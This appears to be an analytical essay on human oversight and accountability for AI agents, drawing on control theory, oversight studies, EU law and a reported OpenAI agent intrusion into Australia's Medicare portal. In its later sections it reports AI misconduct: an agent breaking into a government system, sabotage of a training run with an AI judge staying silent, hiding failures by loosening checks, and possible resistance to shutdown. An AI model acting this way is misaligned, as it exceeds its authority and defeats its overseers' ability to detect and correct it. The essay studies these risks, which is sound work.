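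Engineers studied this kind of work long before AI agents existed. Thomas Sheridan's theory of *supervisory control* describes what happens to operators when a machine takes over the operating. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, list the supervisor's five functions in his theory:

1. Plan what the machine should do and how.
2. Teach the machine the plan. For an AI agent, this means configuring it and writing its instructions.
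3. Monitor the machine as it works.
4. Intervene when necessary.
5. Learn from the results what to do better next time.

Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and recurring anomalies begin to look normal. Automation also reduces how much monitoring is worthwhile, because a supervisor who checks every action loses the time the machine was supposed to save.

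The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they would need to step in when the automation fails. The team leader may not have planned a week's closures herself in the two years since the agent arrived. The first week she has to plan will probably be an unusual one, such as the week after a huge sale, because the agent handles the ordinary weeks. Her successor may never have planned one at all. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews said that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills rusty.

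The overseer of a more reliable agent may therefore need more deliberate practice, since the job itself provides less. Salgado-Criado suggests simulators like those in the nuclear industry, with scenarios based on records of past events. The refund department could replay old sale weeks and have the team leader handle them without the agent.

Baum and colleagues respond to the weakness of monitoring by moving most of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a periodic look at overall patterns would miss too much. They propose that she write in advance a *normative agenda* that sets out rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter over to her. Afterwards, she inspects the records and revises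 the agenda.

At the refund department, the agenda might let an agent refuse claims of up to £100 by itself but require it to pass larger ones to a clerk. It might also require the agent to stop refusing claims if complaints double within a week. Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways such a scheme can fail: the agenda may be badly specified, the system may translate it badly, the agent may not comply with it, or the inspection afterwards may miss the problem.

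Their proposal is philosophical and doesn't test how well people write such agendas. In experiments by Vafa and colleagues, users often failed to get what they wanted from a model by rewriting instructions, which suggests that teaching an agent is difficult too. Conditions for handing over a case also protect only against problems that someone has foreseen. The OpenAI engineers who noticed strange traffic in May 2026 did not suspect that separate agents were communicating, so they would probably not have written a condition for it.

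Baum and colleagues also distinguish delegating to an agent from delegating to a person. A manager can rely on a subordinate's professional training, ask whether the subordinate sees why something matters, and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. A manager can't count on any of this with an AI agent, because the agent has no such training and a conversation may not change its dispositions. The manager therefore has to make explicit what a colleague would already understand. Overseeing a person and overseeing an agent may require different work even if both would run the queue identically, and an organisation that compares the two should account for that work.

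### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

The best-known criticism of human oversight is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policy documents. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), critics such as Green see little evidence that people can reliably improve a system's decisions. People accept wrong outputs because they trust the system too much, and override correct ones because they trust it too little. Oversight may then serve mainly to make a flawed system look legitimate. Green wanted evidence that people could oversee a system before a law relied on them to oversee it.

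Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with a programming agent. Each of their 36 participants used the agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with an error that the automatic checks caught, and one with a *silent defect*, an error that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done.

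| When participants met a silent defect | Silent defects they fixed |
|---|---|
| First round | 10 of 36 |
| Second round | 18 of 35 |
| Immediately after a visible failure, in either round | 12 of 24 |
| After a visible failure and then one correct function | 1 of 11 |

People improved in the second round but still missed almost half of the silent defects. A visible failure seems to have made them more careful only briefly. That finding is tentative, because the last row comes from six people, and overall they fixed about as many silent defects before a visible failure as after one. Results also varied widely between tasks, with participants fixing 8% of the silent defects in one function and 75% in another.

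Participants rarely knew when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed in a function with a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who fixed the defect were about equally confident. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the functions they fixed and 5.8 on those they did not. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the functions they fixed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judges its overseers by their confidence or by how much they type may therefore learn little about how many errors they catch.

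The participants checked each function before handing it over, so in Salgado-Criado's terms they were part of the controller. The results still matter for oversight, because an overseer who reads a sample of an agent's decisions also has to find errors in plausible work. But most participants were programmers of intermediate skill working with unfamiliar code, and experienced refund clerks might do better at checking refusals. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

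Evidence from real work is less controlled but supports the same conclusion. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) analysed the errors that a person and a team of AI agents made and corrected during three scientific experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialised agents introduced. The lead agent introduced about half of all errors and caught nearly half. The person rarely fixed anything, but often spotted problems that needed scientific judgement, especially when an agent had drawn a graph of the results. These figures probably overstate how well the whole team caught errors, since errors that nobody noticed would be hard to count.

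Companies nevertheless depend heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before someone intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Because the runs are so short, many of these people are part of the controller by Salgado-Criado's definition. If companies allow longer runs, they will need more of what he calls oversight.

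People can still be useful in these positions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reviews several systems in which an agent and a person working together did better than the agent alone. Even catching a quarter of an agent's errors helps. The danger is that the organisation assumes the person catches nearly all of them and gives the agent more authority as a result.

### Reading 100 decisions out of 10,000

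Suppose an agent at a larger retailer decides 10,000 refund claims a day, and a reviewer reads a random 100 of them. If a share e of the decisions is wrong, the chance that she sees no error is about (1 − e)^100.

| Error rate | Wrong decisions that day | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 61% |
| 2% | 200 | 13% |

At an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer finds no errors in her sample on most days, even though 50 customers a day receive a wrong decision. Even at 2%, she finds none on about one day in eight. Combining several days gives her better evidence. The probability of five error-free samples in a row is 8% at an error rate of 0.5%, and less than one in 20,000 at 2%. So after five such days she can practically rule out a rate of 2%, but not 0.5%, at which the agent would have made 250 wrong decisions in that time.

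This calculation assumes that she recognises every error she reads. Suppose she recognises only 28%, the share of silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed in the first round. At a true error rate of 2%, the chance that she reports no error rises from 13% to 57%. Her reports would look almost the same as those of a perfect reviewer checking an agent that made a quarter as many errors.

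The retailer can measure how many errors its human reviewer misses by adding known errors to the decisions she checks. Suppose it plants 20 wrong decisions over a month and she finds six, or 30%. In the same month, she reads 2,000 real decisions and reports 12 errors. If she is equally good at finding planted and real errors, those 2,000 decisions contained about 40 errors, a rate of 2%. The same test works for an AI reviewer, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's confidence.

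A random sample also tends to miss errors that affect a small group. Suppose all 50 wrong decisions concern customers with foreign bank cards, and the agent refuses every one of their claims. The daily sample would include one such claim every two days on average. A reviewer who picked out five of these claims would see the problem at once, but she would first have to think of checking this group. The hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* has a similar risk, because the interview transcription software makes more mistakes with some applicants than with others.

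Software can help by selecting doubtful decisions for review. The reviewer then finds more errors per hour, but she can no longer estimate the overall error rate from what she finds, so part of the sample should remain random. How well the software selects decisions may matter as much as how accurate the agent is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the retailer, even the lower figure would mean reading almost 3,000 decisions a day.

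*The CASE Framework* turns Ashby's law of requisite variety into a condition for human oversight of an agent. The variety that people can handle, multiplied by the effect of their tools, must at least match the peak variety of the agent's behaviour. If a reviewer can judge 100 decisions a day and the agent makes 10,000 that are all different, her tools have to multiply her capacity by 100. This is a useful warning against relying on a single reviewer. In practice, though, many decisions will be nearly identical, and one policy change or press of a stop button can deal with thousands of them. The condition can't be tested until someone has decided which differences between decisions matter.

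### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for an overseer to be effective, which they define as being able to reduce risk. They treat each condition as a matter of degree.

| Condition | What it requires of the overseer | Closest idea in control theory |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Controllability |
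| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the risk and about how to reduce it | Observability |
| Self-control | Can choose an action and carry it out | None |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk | None |

An overseer may need only a stop button to have causal power, whereas controllability requires being able to bring the system to any state. But causal power also depends on whether anyone will act on the overseer's instructions, which the rank test for controllability doesn't measure. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a warning that the organisation ignores by default. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

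Epistemic access likewise differs from observability. A system is observable if someone could work out its state, but an overseer has epistemic access only if she actually knows enough, including what her interventions will do and which outcomes are acceptable. The team leader may receive data that reveal every wrong refusal and still lack epistemic access because she has only ten minutes to read them. If she sees the agent's answer first, she may also notice mainly the evidence that supports it.

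Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and follow through. It fails if she is severely sleep-deprived, or if the work is so dull that nobody could keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job in which almost nothing ever happens.

An overseer lacks fitting intentions if they don't care, have conflicting interests or mean harm. For example, a racist who oversees a university's admissions software could override its high rankings of applicants of colour. This person may see everything and have full authority, so the software would pass the tests of observability and controllability, but more information and authority would make the overseer more harmful.

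Conflicting duties can have a milder form of the same effect. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI's selection. These duties conflict if correcting unfairness means inviting people who look less suitable on paper. In Salgado-Criado's interviews, companies often judged their analysts by business results, which gives an overseer a reason to tolerate whatever is profitable.

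### Whether incentives would fill the gap

A modeller might try to supply the two missing conditions by adding the overseer's incentives to the model. Suppose the team leader thinks that a refusal is wrong with probability p. If she overrides it, she has to write a report, which takes c minutes. If she lets a wrong refusal stand, someone finds out with probability q, and she then spends L minutes explaining herself. If she cares only about her own time, she overrides the refusal when

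p·q·L > c

Suppose the report takes 15 minutes and the explanation takes 300. If one in ten uncorrected errors is discovered, she overrides a refusal only when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If only one in fifty is discovered, she never overrides a refusal, even when she is certain that the customer deserves the money. Shortening the report to three minutes would then make her override refusals she thinks are more likely wrong than right, as in the first case.

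Incentives belong in the model, and they explain why accountability can have opposite effects. Sterz and colleagues expect that overseers who must justify their conduct will often pay more attention, but that those who have to file a report after each override may stop overriding. Incentives also depend on observability, because the shop can reward or penalise the team leader only for errors that somebody eventually discovers.

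But incentives can't give overseers the fitting intentions. The team leader above and one who cares about the customers behave alike when errors nearly always come to light. When errors rarely come to light, only the leader who cares about the customers corrects them. Incentives are weakest where nobody else is likely to notice an error, which is also where overseers matter most.

A modeller could represent the second team leader by adding the customer's loss to what she tries to minimise, weighted by how much she cares about it. As with the weights in the optimal control model of a pilot, someone would have to find this weight by asking her or watching what she does. The model can then predict the results of an intention, but it can't create the intention or show in advance that she has it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that interesting, satisfying work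 makes suitable intentions more likely, but notes that designers may be unable to prevent people with conflicting interests or ill will from doing the job badly.

Incentives help even less with self-control. A modeller can treat a tired overseer as a sensor that catches, say, 60% of errors in the first hour of a shift and 30% in the fourth. A bonus may make her try harder, but it won't make her less tired. Shorter shifts or more varied work would probably help more.

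Incentives apply less well to an AI overseer. Baum and colleagues note that economic theories of delegation assume an agent has interests of its own that payment can align with the employer's. For AI agents, they instead consider the possibility that training or use has given the agent dispositions that diverge from its instructions. An AI reviewer doesn't need sleep or fear dismissal, so the shop can't rely on job design or penalties to keep it attentive. The shop has to test the reviewer, for example with planted errors, and repeat the tests as its memory or model changes.

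### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
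- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Sterz and colleagues find that this list covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but includes almost nothing equivalent to fitting intentions. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use such systems to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In Salgado-Criado's terms, the list mixes two jobs: deciding in each case whether to follow the output, which makes someone part of the controller, and being able to stop the system from outside, which makes someone an overseer. A company that gives both jobs to the same person may have nobody else to notice that person's mistakes.

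These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for high-risk systems in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers software that manages people who get work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. It requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions and their effects on workers. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including the authority to override the software. Platforms must also involve workers' representatives in evaluating the effects of the decisions at least every two years.

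The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. This makes overriding a decision less personally risky for the team leader. It removes one reason for a conscientious overseer to stay silent, though it can't make an indifferent one care about couriers. The list in Article 14 contains no such protection.

Under the directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. This puts a person in the loop, an arrangement that needs separate oversight and is open to Green's criticism. If the software recommends 200 suspensions in a day and one employee has a minute for each, the employee will have taken those decisions only formally. Workers can at least demand an explanation and speak to a contact person authorised to discuss the case, which may reveal errors the employee missed.

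The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which governments had to pass by 2 December 2026. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) added Lithuania to the countries that met the deadline, and noted that several others already had laws covering parts of the directive. In much of the EU, older employment law therefore still determines whether a platform may discipline an overseer for overriding its software.

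## Why control does not settle who is accountable

Suppose the refund department wrongly refuses a customer an £80 refund. The AI agent has kept the backlog at its target, and the team leader has checked a sample of refusals every Friday. The customer wants an explanation and her money. A control diagram of the department shows who chose the number of closures and who checked the refusals, but it doesn't show who is accountable to the customer.

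### An actor, a forum and consequences

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a duty to explain one's conduct to a forum that can question, judge and impose consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he calls whoever has this duty the actor.

If the customer complains to a consumer ombudsman, the shop is the actor and the ombudsman is the forum. The shop must explain the refusal, and the ombudsman can ask for the clerk's notes, decide that the refusal was wrong and order the shop to pay. Other arrangements have only some of these elements. A shop that publishes its refusal rate gives information, but nobody can question the shop about it. A customer who posts an angry review passes judgement, but the shop doesn't owe her a reply.

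When many people contributed to a decision, the forum also has to choose whom to treat as the actor. Bovens lists four options. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account, make the person at the top answer for everyone, hold every member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution (some researchers have tried to calculate such shares). The ombudsman would probably deal with the company without finding out who the clerk was, while the head of customer service might question only the clerk.

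The equations for the refund department contain closures, complaints and a backlog, but no variable for an obligation to explain or a right to ask. Two shops could have the same agent, the same gain and delay, and the same share of wrong refusals. One belongs to an ombudsman scheme, and its board questions the head of customer service every quarter. The other belongs to no scheme, and its board never asks questions. If the staff behave alike, the two shops will have the same backlog every day and a modeller would draw the same loop for both, although only the first shop's customers can make anyone answer to them.

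An analyst could add the ombudsman to the diagram as another, slower controller who receives information about refusals and sends back orders to pay. This would help predict what the shop will do. But the arrow for an explanation looks the same whether the shop has to give one or chooses to. A fine and a theft of the same amount would also have the same effect on the shop's bank balance. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs to know the law, the contracts and the organisation's own rules.

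### Should people answer only for what they control?

We could use the diagram to settle more questions of accountability if people were accountable only for what they control. Management accountants have a rule of this kind, the *controllability principle*, under which a company should evaluate managers only on results they can influence. If a flood in the warehouse doubled the number of returns, the team leader would not lose her bonus for it.

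The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) that the principle can exclude useful evidence. Suppose an owner can't see a manager's effort e and sees only her result y, which also depends on luck. The owner could take a second measure z into account as well. He can ignore it without loss only if

f(y, z | e) = g(y, z)·h(y | e)

where f is the probability of seeing the two measures together, given her effort. On the right, effort appears only alongside y, so an owner who knows y learns nothing further about her effort from z. If the equation does not hold, z is *informative* and belongs in the evaluation, even if the manager has no influence on it.

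For example, a sales manager's result is the sum of her own contribution and the market's. The market's contribution swings with a variance of 100, so its standard deviation is 10 points. She can't influence her rivals' results, but they have a correlation of 0.8 with the market's contribution. Once the owner uses them to predict that contribution, the remaining variance is

100 × (1 − 0.8²) = 36

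and the standard deviation falls from 10 points to 6. If the rivals' results also have a variance of 100, the best prediction is 0.8 times their departure from normal.

| | Her result | Rivals' results | Predicted effect of the market | Estimate of her own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | 8 above plan | 15 above normal | +12 | 4 below plan |
| Second manager | 2 below plan | 10 below normal | −8 | 6 above plan |

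The second manager looks better than the first once the owner considers the rivals, which reverses the initial comparison. But the remaining standard deviation is 6 for each manager, so one quarter is still weak evidence that the second did better work.

Rick Antle and Joel Demski applied this reasoning to accounting in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* (1988). They showed that evaluating a manager may require measures she cannot influence, and that some measures she can influence may be unnecessary because other measures already contain the same information.

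Holmström's manager dislikes risk, so removing luck from her pay also makes the job more attractive. This benefit doesn't apply to an AI agent, which receives no pay. But before deciding whether to keep the agent, the shop still has to find out whether a good result came from the agent or the market, and rivals' results help with that too.

The shop may also consider the agent's wrong refusals when it evaluates the team leader, although she made none of them, because careful oversight should reduce their number. A single wrong refusal is much weaker evidence of how good the oversight is. The reviewer at the larger retailer reads 100 decisions out of 10,000, so she does not see about 99% of the errors, however good she is. If one of those errors reaches the newspapers, it is almost no evidence of how well she works.

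### Blame without control

A person who had little control over an automated system may still be blamed for its failures, including by their employer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

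One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel showed only that a relief valve had been sent the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut, but it had stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water. She argues that accounts of the accident nevertheless concentrated on the operators' mistakes.

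A control model can help someone in this position defend herself. If the team leader had one minute to check a refusal that needed twenty, or could see the error but had no authority to reverse it, the diagram and the records are evidence that she could not have prevented the harm. The forum still has to judge that evidence, because she may have had an earlier chance to refuse the job, ask for more time or report that the checks were useless. A driver who falls asleep has no control at the moment of the crash, but people still blame him for setting off exhausted.

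### Control without anyone to blame

People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person knows what it will do and can control it. But a machine that learns while it operates can change the rules it follows, so its maker may be unable to predict its behaviour. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible for behaviour that the maker could neither predict nor control. The machine can't take the blame either, so nobody can be held responsible.

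The refund agent could create such a gap. After six months of updating its memory, it begins to refuse claims from customers who write in a certain style. The developer never saw this in tests, and the team leader saw only the totals. Both can truthfully say they neither chose the rule nor knew about it.

Law and organisations can already hold someone accountable for an act without showing that they controlled it. The head of customer service may have to explain the refusals because her role includes answering for the department. In many legal systems, an employer must compensate people whom its employees wrongfully injure in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised those employees carefully. An AI agent isn't an employee, so a court or parliament would have to extend this rule to cover it. Under *strict liability*, someone who keeps a dangerous animal, for example, may have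 to pay for the harm it does even if they weren't careless.

These rules can get the customer her £80, but they don't show that anybody deserves moral blame. Matthias can therefore accept all of them and still argue that there is a moral gap. His argument is weaker when somebody knew that the agent was unpredictable and still gave it authority to refuse claims. That person controlled the decision to use it and can be asked to justify the risk.

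The gap is harder to fill when several organisations' agents interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of deployment. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share an environment with agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. Suppose the shop's agent and a courier company's agent settle claims for damaged parcels with each other, and their interaction leads them to reject valid claims regularly. Each company can change only its own agent, and each can blame the other's. The report identifies who is in a position to act on each risk it examines, and for some risks it identifies nobody. A shared rule could settle in advance which company answers to the customer, but on the open internet there may be no such rule.

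### What changes when an agent replaces a person

If the agent and the team leader would choose the same number of closures on every day in the shop's records, the interchangeability assumption seems safe for calculating the backlog. But replacing her with the agent removes someone the shop could question, discipline or dismiss. The Spanish companies that Salgado-Criado studied kept human overseers mainly because they wanted somebody to be accountable.

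DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, uses the term *accountability asymmetry* for the difference between what humans and AI agents stand to lose by their actions. He gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It can make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, but this would also hide evidence that the physics is wrong. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her career, and she knows that before she acts. The agent has no career to risk, and if its instructions reward finished runs strongly enough, it might loosen the tolerance even when it predicts that doing so will hide the problem.

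After such an incident, engineers can retrain the agent, remove its tools or shut it down. In a control diagram, this looks much like replacing a manager. But a dismissed manager loses income and standing, and the prospect of that loss influenced her earlier decisions. The agent has no salary to lose and no property from which to pay damages. DeBardeleben counts both the engineers' response and the manager's dismissal as feedback, but only the dismissal as accountability.

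He distinguishes four things that people often treat as one when they say an agent is safe to trust. The table shows how each applies to the refund department.

| | What it acts on | What it can do | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The agent's behaviour | Make the agent less likely to refuse valid claims | Gives the agent no personal stake in the result |
| Accountability | The team leader | Make her future depend on her decisions | Does not carry over to the agent that replaces her |
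| Liability | The shop or the software vendor | Give the company a reason to prevent and repair harm | Affects the agent only through the company's choices |
| Structural trust | The arrangements around the agent | Limit, review and reverse its decisions | Does not make the agent answerable |

DeBardeleben doesn't measure how much the fear of consequences improves people's decisions, and he concedes that this pressure is often weak. If the agent and the team leader make the same decisions, the agent's training has already achieved whatever that fear achieved in her. The difference may appear only when the consequences change. Suppose the shop announces that anyone who knowingly refuses a valid claim will be dismissed. The team leader will probably be more careful for as long as she believes it. An agent that reads the announcement may also change its behaviour, because text influences a language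 model, but the threat affects it only as an instruction, whether or not the shop ever dismisses anybody.

Designers might try to give an agent something to lose, such as an interest in continuing to operate. DeBardeleben warns that such an agent might resist being shut down or hide its defects. People also hide mistakes when they fear punishment, but it would be strange to create this problem deliberately in a system that the shop can otherwise inspect and switch off.

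The opposing view is that this matters little, because companies already answer for machines. The manufacturer, airline or hospital answers in court for what an autopilot or a medical device does. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* quotes Loris Degioanni, founder of the cybersecurity company Sysdig, as saying that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task, a password or a tool. On this view, the shop chose the agent and gave it authority, so the shop answers for the agent's refusals. The customer may be better off, since the shop has more money than a clerk and can't blame one careless employee.

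DeBardeleben accepts that the company should be accountable, and says that his argument depends on it. He argues that the prospect of a lawsuit may make the company careful but doesn't stop the agent from sending a particular refusal, so the company has to turn its liability into limits that apply before the agent acts. He proposes that whatever suggests an action should never be its only approver and auditor, and that the reviewer should have different information or a different task. A second model may not be enough. He cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and the AI judge did not report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

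This reply does little to weaken the opposing view, because airlines and manufacturers also respond to liability with tests, limits and maintenance, and a company that uses agents can do the same. The reply does show that naming an accountable company is not enough if the company has no practical way to restrain the agent. An agent with internet access can do many things that nobody listed, whereas an autopilot performs a narrow set of tasks that its maker can test thoroughly.

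### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Australia had not deployed the agent, but its parliament then had to find someone to answer for the breach.

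| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |
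| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government responds to an official review | 144 |

(It was still 18 June in the United States at the time of the access, and most reports give that date.)

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing its agents' past activity after the attack on Hugging Face. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server, but that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and critics asked why the company had not informed the government then, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*.

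At the hearing in Sydney, OpenAI was the actor and a parliamentary committee on AI was the forum. Altman declined to appear, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. When the committee asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers, he said staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

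Explanation, questioning and judgement therefore all took place. But the committee relied on OpenAI for the information it needed to begin. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. An actor that can choose whether a forum hears about its conduct is only partly accountable to that forum, even if it is candid at the hearing.

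Committee member Aaron Violi asked Kwon whether staff had used AI to write the email. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. According to HotNews.ro, the *Guardian* then reported that OpenAI's legal and security staff had used AI for parts of it, and that people had reviewed and sent the final version. Although AI helped draft the explanation, the company gave it, and Kwon had to answer for how his colleagues had written it.

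The Australian government also had to explain itself. On 23 November, after a senator's request, the minister responsible for Services Australia released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They show that nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the first notice to the prime minister's office. On 19 September, a member of the minister's staff suggested that Services Australia inform the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". This expectation of being questioned is the pressure DeBardeleben describes, and it affected a decision before any forum had met. The agency's head of cybersecurity had also planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. People who expect to have to answer can thus share information with one forum and try to delay its release to another.

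Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and would notify affected organisations before it fully understood an incident. OpenAI told the state government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the Medicare portal. In control terms, this shortened the delay considerably. These changes do not settle whether OpenAI should be penalised for the original incident.

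So far, reports describe no legal penalty. The government called the agent "rogue" and its conduct unacceptable, but described the effects as minor. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites the *Guardian*'s report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This procedural reason does not establish that the company acted lawfully. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law. Bovens also counts bad publicity as a possible consequence, and OpenAI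 received a lot of it.

The larger consequences are for future incidents. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review but did not publish the review. It plans to create a regulator that can penalise AI companies, and to introduce the legislation in 2027. One recommendation is to consider requiring companies to report incidents within a fixed time, rather than leaving reporting to their discretion. Companies that report promptly may receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. This could bring more incidents to light, since a company that expects punishment for every disclosure has a reason to stay silent, but it would also reduce the consequences for those that disclose.

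Another recommendation is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable precautions. The company could not avoid liability just by saying that it never intended the agent's particular action, the excuse that worried Matthias. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But to decide which precautions were reasonable, a court would still need to know what the company could see and change at the time.

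According to Bot Mutiny, the AI researcher Toby Walsh told the *Guardian* that AI companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. Criminal liability would restore the personal stake that disappears when an agent replaces an employee, because executives can lose their liberty and reputation. But it might create another crumple zone, this time at the top of the company, unless the law also required proof of what each executive knew and could have done.

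## Attempts to write responsibility and accountability into the model

When a court or parliamentary committee asks what someone knew and could have done, a control model can provide part of the answer. Several researchers have therefore tried to add responsibility to the model itself, as a limit on each controller, a score or a set of axioms. Others ask which reasons a system responds to, or what an organisation must be able to show about its decisions.

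### Responsibility within authority, authority within ability

Engineers who design automated cars have to decide what the driver answers for when software does most of the driving. In 2012, Frank Flemisch and other engineers working on such cars proposed conditions for any person or machine that shares control. *Ability* means having the skill and the resources, including time, to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out. Authority is what the controller may do. *Responsibility* is a duty that others give the controller beforehand and judge it by afterwards. For each controller, they wanted

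responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

They added that whoever has more control should carry more responsibility, and that the people behind a machine carry the machine's share. In the most extreme violation, a machine would do the whole task while a person kept all the responsibility.

Suppose the refund agent now decides claims by itself and refuses 60 a day. The team leader may reverse any refusal, and the shop holds her responsible for all of them. A proper check takes her 20 minutes, so she could check only 24 a day even if she did nothing else.

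| Refusals a day | Team leader | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can check 24 | Can decide 60 |
| Authority | May reverse 60 | May make 60 |
| Responsibility | Answers for 60 | Answers for none |

The team leader answers for 36 refusals a day that she can't check. The shop could hire another reviewer, let the agent refuse fewer claims by itself, or hold her responsible only for checking 24 refusals a day well. The shop can discover the problem before anything goes wrong, whereas people usually notice a moral crumple zone only after an accident.

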